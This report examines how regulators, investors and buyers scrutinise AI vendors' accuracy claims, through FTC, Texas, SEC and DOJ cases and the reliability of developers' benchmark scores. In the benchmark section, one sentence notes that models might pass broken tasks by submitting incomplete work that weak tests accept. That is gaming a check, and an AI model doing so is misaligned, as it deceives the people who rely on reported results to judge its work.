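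Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. A factual claim about a product is deceptive if it is false, or if the seller had no reasonable basis for it when making it. Lawyers call the required evidence "substantiation". The amount required depends on the claim, including how much harm it would do if false and how much proof would cost. A seller that advertises a particular level of proof, such as "tests show 98%", must have at least that level of proof.

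The second ground is especially useful against AI products because FTC staff don't have to show that the product fails. They can ask the company for its evidence, and if it has none, or tested the product only on a different task, the claim is unlawful even if a later test supports it.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text. On its website, the company advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and said it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. An unlimited subscription cost $49 a month.

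According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build or train the model inside the tool. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

The students had also published their test results, which showed that the 98.3% was correct for academic text. On a mix of non-academic human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado applied the 98.3% to other kinds of writing without testing the model on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted, or on writing from the other AI models named in its advertisements, such as Claude and Bard.

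When the FTC announced the case, it reported the share of AI texts the tool detected (53.2%) as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text (53%). An official also said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". But if the 53.2% and the 74.5% accuracy come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool correctly identified about 96% of the human texts, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

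Suppose a magazine runs 1,000 submissions through the tool, and AI wrote 100 of them.

| | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the tool were 98.3% accurate on both kinds of text | 98 | 15 | 87% |
| On the students' figures for non-academic text | 53 | 38 | 58% |

The magazine would miss nearly half the AI texts and wrongly suspect 38 writers, so the advertised figure was badly misleading even though the tool did better than a coin toss. The coin-toss comparison does suit one group of customers, the marketers who wanted to know whether anyone would detect their AI-written copy, because only the 53.2% figure mattered to them.

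### From investigation to order

The case went through four steps.

1. FTC staff investigated and gave Workado a draft complaint.
2. Workado signed a consent agreement, in which it neither admitted nor denied the allegations.
3. In April 2025 the commissioners voted 3–0 to accept the agreement, and then invited public comments for 30 days.
4. They received two comments, declined the changes that both proposed, and issued the final order on 21 August 2025.

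No judge examined the evidence at any of these steps. The advertisements in the complaint had already stopped running in June 2024.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* lasts 20 years. It bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, meaning tests that qualified people ran objectively using methods their profession accepts. The company must keep its test data, a record of how it kept training data out of the test, its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected uses, and any evidence that contradicts its claims. Having to justify its test data would have exposed the original problem, because research abstracts are an obviously poor test for a tool that checks marketing copy.

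Workado paid nothing for its first offence, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). But each later violation of the FTC's order can cost it up to $53,088.

The order does less for buyers. Workado must tell its subscribers by email that, according to the FTC, the company lacked proof for the 98% claim. The prescribed email does not include the 74.5% or 53.2% figures, and it does not go to people who used the free version or whose writing someone else checked with the tool.

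Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tool for independent testing. The FTC declined because it considered the rule on evidence sufficient. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although one of its provisions still refers to it. Unlike the FTC, a school considering the tool cannot demand to see Workado's evidence.

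### A robot lawyer and a listening tool

DoNotPay, a US company, sold a legal service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 under an order dated January 2025.

In its "Active Listening" case of May 2026, the FTC accused Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, of selling an AI advertising tool that did not exist. The firms told small businesses that AI would pick out relevant conversations overheard by phones and other smart devices, then aim ads at the people speaking. The FTC alleged that the firms collected no voice data and instead bought email lists from data brokers, which they resold at a large markup.

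Cox launched the service in 2023, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000*. The two smaller firms agreed to pay $25,000 each, bringing the total to $930,000, and the FTC plans to use the money to compensate Cox's customers. The orders became final in August, as MLex reported in *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026). Customers could easily have missed the deception, since an email list can bring in some business too. They would have learned more by asking to see where the recordings came from than by counting sales.

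The FTC also charged the smaller firms with supplying the marketing material that Cox used to mislead its customers. A company that writes false marketing material can be liable even when an institution buys the product through a reseller.

### Texas and Pieces Technologies

The case most relevant to hospitals was brought by a state. It involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software that reads a patient's record and drafts a summary for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, using "hallucination" to mean an incorrect or misleading output.

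On 18 September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement under the state's consumer-protection law. His office said its investigation had found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about accuracy and safety. The settlement did not establish the true rate.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal, in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying such errors by severity. The lack of a common system makes an unexplained error rate harder to defend, because a hospital can't interpret a rate of "severe" errors without knowing what the vendor counts as severe.

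The settlement, an "assurance of voluntary compliance", carried no penalty, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* sets out what Pieces promised to do for five years:

- explain what any advertised accuracy measure means and how the company calculated it
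- make no misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products or how it tests them
- tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what the products are for, and what limitations and risks to patients it knows of

Pieces could avoid the first duty by having an outside auditor substantiate its figures, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company says the state can rescind the agreement on request after one year.

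These promises give hospitals information they could have demanded before buying. Some hospitals may have had a reason not to press the company. Two health systems were prominent investors in the $25 million in new funding that Pieces announced a week before the settlement, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

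### What a rate of one in 100,000 requires

To support the company's figure, a tester would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. The rule of three gives this number (3 ÷ 0.00001) for putting the 95% upper limit on the error rate below 1 in 100,000. If the tester finds one severe error, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

Someone also has to check the summaries. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel found that a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label the errors in one AI-written summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. Pieces stated three different error rates at different times, and the amount of checking needed to support each one varies enormously.

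| Severe error rate below | Where Pieces stated it | Error-free summaries needed | Hours of checking at 92 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Press release, August 2023 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Advertising that Texas challenged | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | The chief executive's goal, August 2023 | 3,000,000 | 4,600,000 |

At that pace, reviewing the summaries in the middle row would take one full-time clinician about 250 years. A faster search, for severe errors only, would take 25,000 hours at five minutes a summary, which a company with $25 million in new funding might just be able to afford.

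The first row comes from Pieces Technologies (2023), which announced that its software had written more than a million summaries with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. The same release gives the rate as "<.001", the same number written as a proportion. The later advertisements gave the rate as "<.001%", a hundred times lower. The software may have improved that much, or someone may have added a percent sign to the old figure. By September 2024 Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. At the higher rate, up to 5,400 would contain a severe error, and at the lower rate, no more than 54.

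If Pieces treated daily use as its test, since doctors and nurses were reading the summaries anyway, errors that nobody reported would count as successes, as they did in ShotSpotter's accuracy figures. The summaries were also not independent. The first million covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each, and a mistake about a patient's allergy could recur in all 14. If each patient counts as one trial, a record with no errors would at best support a claim that the error rate was below 1 in 24,000.

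Published hospital studies are far smaller. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of another AI tool in which doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. They judged one likely to cause moderate harm and none likely to cause severe harm. That is encouraging, but it is compatible with up to 3% of summaries causing severe harm, about 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

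### The direction of federal policy

Sources disagree about how many AI-washing cases the FTC has brought. DLA Piper (2026), in *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context*, counts Active Listening as the thirteenth since 2024. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The two law firms probably define AI washing differently. Even the higher count is tiny compared with the number of companies selling AI products.

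Few of the cases involve products a hospital or court would buy. The FTC began a sweep called Operation AI Comply in September 2024 with actions against five companies, and three of those cases concerned business-opportunity schemes, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. A later target, Growth Cave, promised software that would "automate nearly 100%" of setting up an online course, but users had to upload advertisements and write messages by hand, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026).

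Still, the FTC increasingly protects business customers as well as individuals. Of the last eight cases on DLA Piper's list, seven involved claims made to businesses. Most of the customers in these cases are entrepreneurs and small firms, but Fleischaker notes that the same standards apply when the buyer is a sophisticated business. A vendor therefore can't defend a false accuracy figure by arguing that a large hospital group should have known better.

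The Trump administration has narrowed other parts of the FTC's work on AI. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it told the agency to reconsider past orders that unduly burden innovation. That December, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr. The FTC had alleged that customers could use Rytr's writing assistant to produce fake reviews. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, it concluded that Rytr had broken no law, because the complaint did not show that Rytr knew of any deceptive use or that anyone had published a false review.

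The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a product, not what the seller claimed it could do. In its order in that case, the FTC also promised to keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, citing DoNotPay as an example. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, calls this a "dual approach".

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. It mainly targets companies that secretly steer their systems away from accurate answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this with the agency's earlier focus on capability claims. Under the proposal, hallucinations alone would not break the law. But DiResta explains that a company could still deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are, as Texas accused Pieces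 of doing.

In its proposed policy statement, the FTC also argues that federal law overrides state AI laws that pressure companies to make their systems less accurate, and it names Colorado's as an example, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). That argument does not obviously cover ordinary state laws against deception, which state attorneys general are applying to AI more often. PYMNTS' *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that the attorneys general are focusing on products sold as replacements for licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers.

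On 14 October 2026 the FTC turned to the largest developers, sending Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents after a series of security incidents involving their models. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, cover marketing materials as well as safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On the same day a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about how safe its chatbot was.

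Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies it did not name, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. These demands are at the first stage of the process Workado went through and do not mean the FTC has found a violation.

### Advertising regulators

Industry bodies also police claims. In the United States, the National Advertising Division reviews national advertising and publishes its decisions, which have no legal force. Fleischaker reports that the Division has objected to demonstrations showing performance the AI cannot consistently deliver, and to productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements.

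Britain's advertising code, much like the FTC's rule, requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the industry funds, can act on a single complaint. It publishes rulings that explain why the advertiser's evidence was or wasn't good enough, so other buyers can learn more from them than from a typical American settlement. The ASA can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot impose fines.

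Since April 2025, a separate British agency, the Competition and Markets Authority, has been able to fine companies without first going to court, by up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, for breaking consumer law. That power protects individual consumers, so a hospital or police force misled by a vendor would have to rely on its contract or on weaker rules about advertising to businesses.

### Does enforcement deter false claims?

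FTC officials argue that enforcement helps honest companies, because competitors' false claims make it harder for them to win customers. A vendor that truthfully advertises 75% accuracy will lose sales to one that falsely advertises 98%. On this view, a single case can also influence companies the FTC never investigates. Law firms have used these cases to urge clients to keep records of their tests, but the firms earn money from such advice, and clients may not follow it. Deterrence is hard to measure because there is no record of the claims companies decide not to make.

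The sums are probably too small to deter a company that weighs only the money. Suppose an inflated figure brings a vendor $2 million in extra profit, and one such vendor in 50 pays $900,000. The expected cost is then $18,000. Bad publicity and legal fees add to this, but Evolv's sales kept growing after its settlement.

The law limits the payments. When a complaint alleges only a breach of the FTC Act, as in the Active Listening case, the FTC must win a final order in its own administrative process and then sue in federal court to recover money. DLA Piper calls this a "limited path". The agency has obtained much larger judgments in cases about earnings schemes, including $18 million against Air AI and $15.7 million against FBA Machine, but it suspended part of the FBA Machine judgment because the defendants could not pay.

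Settlements are quick and cheap for both sides, but they leave the facts unresolved. In the Pieces case, the state considers the error rate "likely inaccurate," the company insists it is correct, and no court has decided who is right. Pieces' existing clients received better disclosures, but they had already bought the product and still had to decide whether to trust it.

Critics of enforcement worry that it burdens honest sellers. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, warned in his dissent from the original Rytr order that treating a tool as illegal because someone might misuse it "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". This is a strong objection to holding toolmakers responsible for their customers' misuse, but a weaker one to requiring evidence for accuracy claims. Workado could have advertised "98.3% accurate on research abstracts" without running any new tests. A small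 company that can't afford to check 300,000 summaries can check 300 and report the result.

Uncertainty about the standard is a more serious problem. Crowell & Moring observe that what counts as competent and reliable evidence for an AI system is still developing. Careful companies may therefore publish no accuracy figures while reckless ones advertise 99%, leaving buyers with less reliable information than before. The FTC could reduce this risk by publishing examples of tests it considers adequate for common products.

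Institutions can use the substantiation rule without waiting for a regulator. A US vendor that advertises an accuracy figure should already have the evidence on file, so a hospital or school can ask for it before signing. The records Workado must keep make a good checklist: the test protocol, the source and mix of the test data, the steps taken to keep training data out of the test, the reasons the data suit the buyer's use, the counts of each type of error, and any results that contradict the claim. The vendor has no general duty to hand these over, but the buyer can make receiving them a condition of the purchase.

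## Do investor-fraud cases protect the institutions that buy AI?

Companies describe their AI to investors as well as to customers, and US law punishes them for misleading investors even if every customer is satisfied. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings civil cases, the Justice Department brings criminal ones, and investors can sue for their losses.

The law bans false statements of material fact in the sale of shares and other investments, as well as statements that mislead by leaving something out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the product failed, and for some violations it has to prove only negligence, not intent. *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing* (Cohen, Beguiristain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agencies are applying existing fraud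 rules to AI.

### Two investment advisers

In March 2024, the SEC brought its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers. Delphia claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI learned from clients' data to predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia had no such capability. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" in 2023 and advertised AI-driven forecasts, and the SEC found those claims false too. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

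These cases protected customers directly because the law on investment advisers covers what advisers tell their clients. The SEC also inspects advisers. Delphia told SEC inspectors in 2021 that it had not used client data as advertised, but it kept making the claims for two more years. No comparable inspector routinely checks the advertising of companies that sell software to schools or police forces.

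### Presto's remote order-takers

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at restaurant drive-throughs. From November 2021, its investor documents described the speech technology as "our technology" or "Presto's". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), every unit Presto installed before September 2022 ran on technology owned by another company, Hi Auto.

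Presto then began installing its own version, and claimed in five filings that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. But the software only turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India used the text to enter every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders went through without "intervention", counting only intervention by the restaurant's own staff. Presto later disclosed that, even by that measure, its own technology averaged 85%. At a typical restaurant using the original version, staff would have left 850 of every 1,000 orders alone, while remote workers entered all 1,000. That might have satisfied a restaurant owner who only wanted to free up staff, but a hospital using a similar service would be sending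 its patients' words to workers abroad.

People inside Presto knew about the problem by January 2023, when an executive objected that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements between October and December 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating. Until then, a stock analyst who covered the company had not known how many orders humans were handling.

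In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. By then a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital had bought the business. The SEC's order names only the old company, but *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the new company kept the team, the customers and the product.

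### Nate's hidden workers

Nate was a shopping app marketed as a way to complete purchases on any retailer's website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors. Prosecutors and the SEC accuse him of fraud, and he has pleaded not guilty.

According to the SEC's complaint (2025), one investor asked in 2020 how often a human had to get involved. Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. The SEC alleges that contract workers were completing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

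The investor had asked the right question and tried the app, but the SEC alleges that Nate had prepared for such checks. Engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. Saniger also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. He restricted access to a dashboard that showed Nate's true automation rate and called the data a "trade secret", according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

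In June 2022, The Information reported that workers in the Philippines were typing in customers' details, and that orders sometimes went through hours after the customer tapped the button. Saniger had told an investor that an order took ten seconds on average. Anyone who placed a few orders under a name Nate didn't know and timed them might have become suspicious. Nate could not raise more money after the article and closed in January 2023.

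Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is free on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reported in June that pretrial motions were due in September and a conference was set for 5 November. The law firm describes the case as the first of its kind to head for trial instead of a settlement.

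| Company | First challenged claim | How the truth became public | Time to exposure | Time to official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | 2019 | SEC order | 4 to 5 years | 4 to 5 years |
| Global Predictions | 2023 | SEC order | Up to 15 months | Up to 15 months |
| Presto | November 2021 | Company's corrections during SEC investigation | About 2 years | 3 years 2 months |
| Nate (alleged) | Spring 2019 | Press report | About 3 years | About 6 years |

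### The cases of 2026

The SEC's newer cases mostly concern money raised from investors. In August 2026 it settled with GenesisAI, a start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors for an online marketplace for AI models. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that the marketplace was never commercially viable, that its revenue forecasts had no reasonable basis and that its customer waiting list did not exist. The founder agreed to pay about $109,000, or 2% of what the company raised. In another complaint this year, the SEC accuses Nathan Fuller of raising about $12.3 million by making false claims, including about the use of AI trading bots.

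The year's most prominent criminal case follows the same pattern. In April, prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for training and business automation. They are accused of fabricating "virtually all" of the company's customer relationships and revenue (Insurance Journal, 2026). Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged false statements as concerning the company's finances. A school would learn little from the charges about whether the software helped people learn.

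The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026 (SEC, 2026), which WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) calls a continued decline. However, the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) links this scrutiny to worries about data-centre spending and circular financing, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases. These worries have little to do with whether a product works on a hospital ward.

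### Investors' own lawsuits

Shareholders can also sue together in a class action. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that compiles figures with Stanford Law School's database of these suits, counted 7 AI-related cases in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Some of these cases have nothing to do with a product's accuracy. Fleischaker reports that investors have filed several more AI-washing suits in 2026. Courts dismiss a little under half of all securities class actions and nearly all the rest settle, so a jury hardly ever decides whether the company's claim was true.

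A dismissal does not show that the company's statements were true either. In March 2026 a court dismissed investors' claims against iLearningEngines' former chief executive and the other defendants. Miller & Chevalier (2026), which represented him, says the court found that the investors had not adequately alleged false statements, intent or a resulting loss. Three weeks later, prosecutors unsealed their charges. Investors usually have to set out specific facts suggesting fraud before they can demand a company's documents, while prosecutors can obtain documents before they bring charges.

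A few private suits do concern how well a working model performs. In one discussed by Corporate Compliance Insights, investors alleged that Opendoor, which buys and resells homes, had exaggerated its pricing algorithm's ability to adjust to a changing housing market. Opendoor agreed in 2025 to pay $39 million. Investors in Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers, made a similar complaint about its model's response to a changing economy, and a court let part of their case proceed in 2023.

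Both companies' revenue depended on their models' predictions. If Opendoor's algorithm overvalues a house, Opendoor loses money, and its shareholders notice. But a sepsis model can miss a patient without affecting the vendor's accounts, so investors are least likely to detect the errors that matter most to a hospital.

### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act protects public buyers more directly than investor-fraud cases do. It makes a company liable for knowingly submitting a false claim for payment to the US government, or causing someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes deliberately avoiding the truth or recklessly disregarding it. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Many states have similar laws covering state money.

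Anyone who knows of the fraud, such as an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, usually 15% to 25% if the government joins the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. Suppose a veterans' hospital pays $2 million for scan-reading software that the vendor knows does not work. If the whole price counts as the loss, the government could recover three times that, or $6 million, and an engineer who sued could receive between $900,000 and $1.5 million if the government joined.

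The SEC pays whistleblowers too, but only if a case brings in more than $1 million in penalties and repayments. The settlements with Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto were all too small, so an employee who risked a career to report one of these firms would have received no award.

The False Claims Act has worked against a software vendor that allegedly cheated on a test. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sells medical record systems, paid $155 million to settle a case under the Act. Doctors received federal subsidies for using certified software, and certification required the software to look up drug codes. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks had typed the 16 codes used in the test directly into its program instead of building the full feature. A technician who had worked on the software for New York City brought the case and received about $30 million. Testers could have caught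 the problem at almost no cost by using 16 unannounced codes.

That case did not involve AI. Neither Cohen and colleagues' survey of AI washing nor Quinn Emanuel's review of AI-disclosure cases includes a case under the False Claims Act. Some may be pending without being public, because whistleblowers' complaints stay sealed while the government investigates.

A case about accuracy would be difficult because the vendor must have made a claim definite enough to be false, and the falsehood must have mattered to the government's decision to pay. Brochures full of phrases like "industry-leading" may not meet the first requirement. On the second, a 2016 Supreme Court ruling treats an agency's decision to pay when it knows a requirement has not been met as strong evidence that the requirement did not matter. An agency that learns its system is inaccurate but renews the contract because its staff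 depend on the system may therefore be giving the vendor a defence. It can protect itself by writing the promised error rates into the contract and objecting in writing when the system misses them.

### What a buyer can take from these cases

Fraud investigators are good at detecting when a company's claimed AI does not exist or is secretly operated by people. They can read internal messages, payroll records and dashboards that no customer would see. In the Presto and Nate cases, investigators could settle the question from these records without anyone having to test the product.

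They have much less experience with a real system that performs worse than its maker claims. Cohen and colleagues thought it possible that prosecutors would one day pursue a company that claims 95% effectiveness for a product that achieves 65%, but their examples so far were more extreme. The closest case in Quinn Emanuel's review is Kubient, whose software was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements. The company told investors that it prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that no data supported the claim, so even this case involved a missing test rather than a disputed result. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day.

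Materiality also limits how well investor law protects patients. A fall in one product's sensitivity from 80% to 60% could be disastrous for a hospital but too small to affect a large company's share price. Epic, which made the sepsis model, has no publicly traded shares.

Hospitals and agencies can still use the documents that securities law requires listed companies to publish. A restaurant chain that read Presto's annual report in October 2023 would have learned that remote workers were entering and correcting orders. Private companies such as Nate publish no such reports, so their customers have to ask for the information. Buyers can start with two good questions that employees of an investment bank asked Presto two months before its disclosure, which were who provided the underlying AI and whether the service could continue if that supplier left. Buyers should also ask what share of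 cases people handle, counting both remote contractors and the buyer's own staff. They should get access to the logs behind the answer, because Nate's investors were given a precise percentage without the dashboard that would have contradicted it.

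## How far can developers' own scores for general-purpose models be trusted?

Many AI products for hospitals, courts and schools run on a general-purpose language model that the vendor rents from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The vendor's brochure may quote the developer's test scores. Most of these come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. The developer usually runs the benchmark itself and chooses the settings and which results to publish. Even an accurately reported score can mislead buyers who compare it with a score obtained under different conditions.

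### How one model can earn several scores

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard test of programming ability. It contains 500 real problems from 12 public software projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, which must then pass tests the model cannot see. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (Arnav, 2026) compared the settings that leading developers reported for this benchmark.

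| Model | Tasks | Reported settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning switched on, average of 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 trials |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | Average of 4 trials |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file and submission tools, average of 10 trials |

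Some of these differences matter much more than others. Averaging 25 trials instead of 5 makes a score less dependent on luck but doesn't push it up or down, whereas scoring only the model's most common answer does. For AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts when it tested its o1 model, but from only 8 when it tested o3. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Its most common answer will be right about 71% of the time with 8 attempts and about 95% with 64. The switch to 8 may therefore have made o3's improvement over o1 look smaller than it was.

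Leaving out tasks can also change a score. OpenAI dropped 23 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks because it had trouble running them. A model that solves 382 of the remaining 477 scores 80%, but on the full set it would score between 76% and 81%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

The tools a model works with usually matter more. A model works on programming tasks through a "scaffold", the software that gives it instructions, lets it open files and run commands, and feeds back the results. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold altered GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. By comparison, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If a buyer compares two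 models run on different scaffolds, the difference in their scores may come mostly from the scaffolds.

A model often does better if it can reason for longer or make more attempts to fix its own mistakes, both of which cost money. A hospital that buys a cheaper setting shouldn't expect to match the score the developer achieved at maximum effort. It can ask the vendor for results at the setting it will pay for.

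Arnav thinks many of the changes have innocent causes, such as technical faults that spoil a few trials just before a launch. Developers can also reasonably argue that their models work best with particular tools. One solution is to publish two scores, one from a common setup and one from the developer's preferred setup.

### Test answers in the training data

A model's training data may also include the test. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public code, which developers use for training, and the original programmers' solutions are public too.

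OpenAI looked for signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it used another model to prompt them over 15 turns and find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One required the model to use the name "edit_only", which was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the project's release notes. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming. It does not estimate how many points memorization added to any model's score.

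The same audit found faults that make scores too low. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions for not matching details that the task description had left out. If those 82 tasks were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most 418 out of 500, or about 84%. As scores approach that limit, further gains become more suspicious.

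OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if a model passed every sound task, it would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. It could do so by guessing unstated requirements, remembering solutions, or submitting incomplete work that some tests let through. The rise may still include a large real improvement, but the benchmark cannot measure its size.

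### The Llama 4 ranking

A developer can also enter a public ranking with a different model from the one it releases. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that a version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. But Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and customers could not download it. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

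Meta's announcement had called the entry an "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have noticed that it differed from the downloadable version. The ranking's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the ranking and revised their rules for entries.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before launching Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and luck typically moved a score by 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The versions probably differed in quality, so choosing the best one would also have brought a real gain. Retesting the chosen version on new votes would show how much of its lead was luck.

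*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends limiting private tests and stopping developers from withdrawing scores. It also suggests that some of the problems may have built up as the operators made successive concessions to large companies. Even a fair ranking of this kind would only measure which answers people like. A court clerk might prefer a fluent, friendly summary of a judgment to a dry one without noticing that the fluent one gets the ruling wrong.

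### What independent reruns find

Independent testers have often confirmed developers' figures. Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, match independent results. When Epoch tried different instructions and settings with one OpenAI model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. A gap of a few points on such a short test is therefore weak evidence that a developer has exaggerated.

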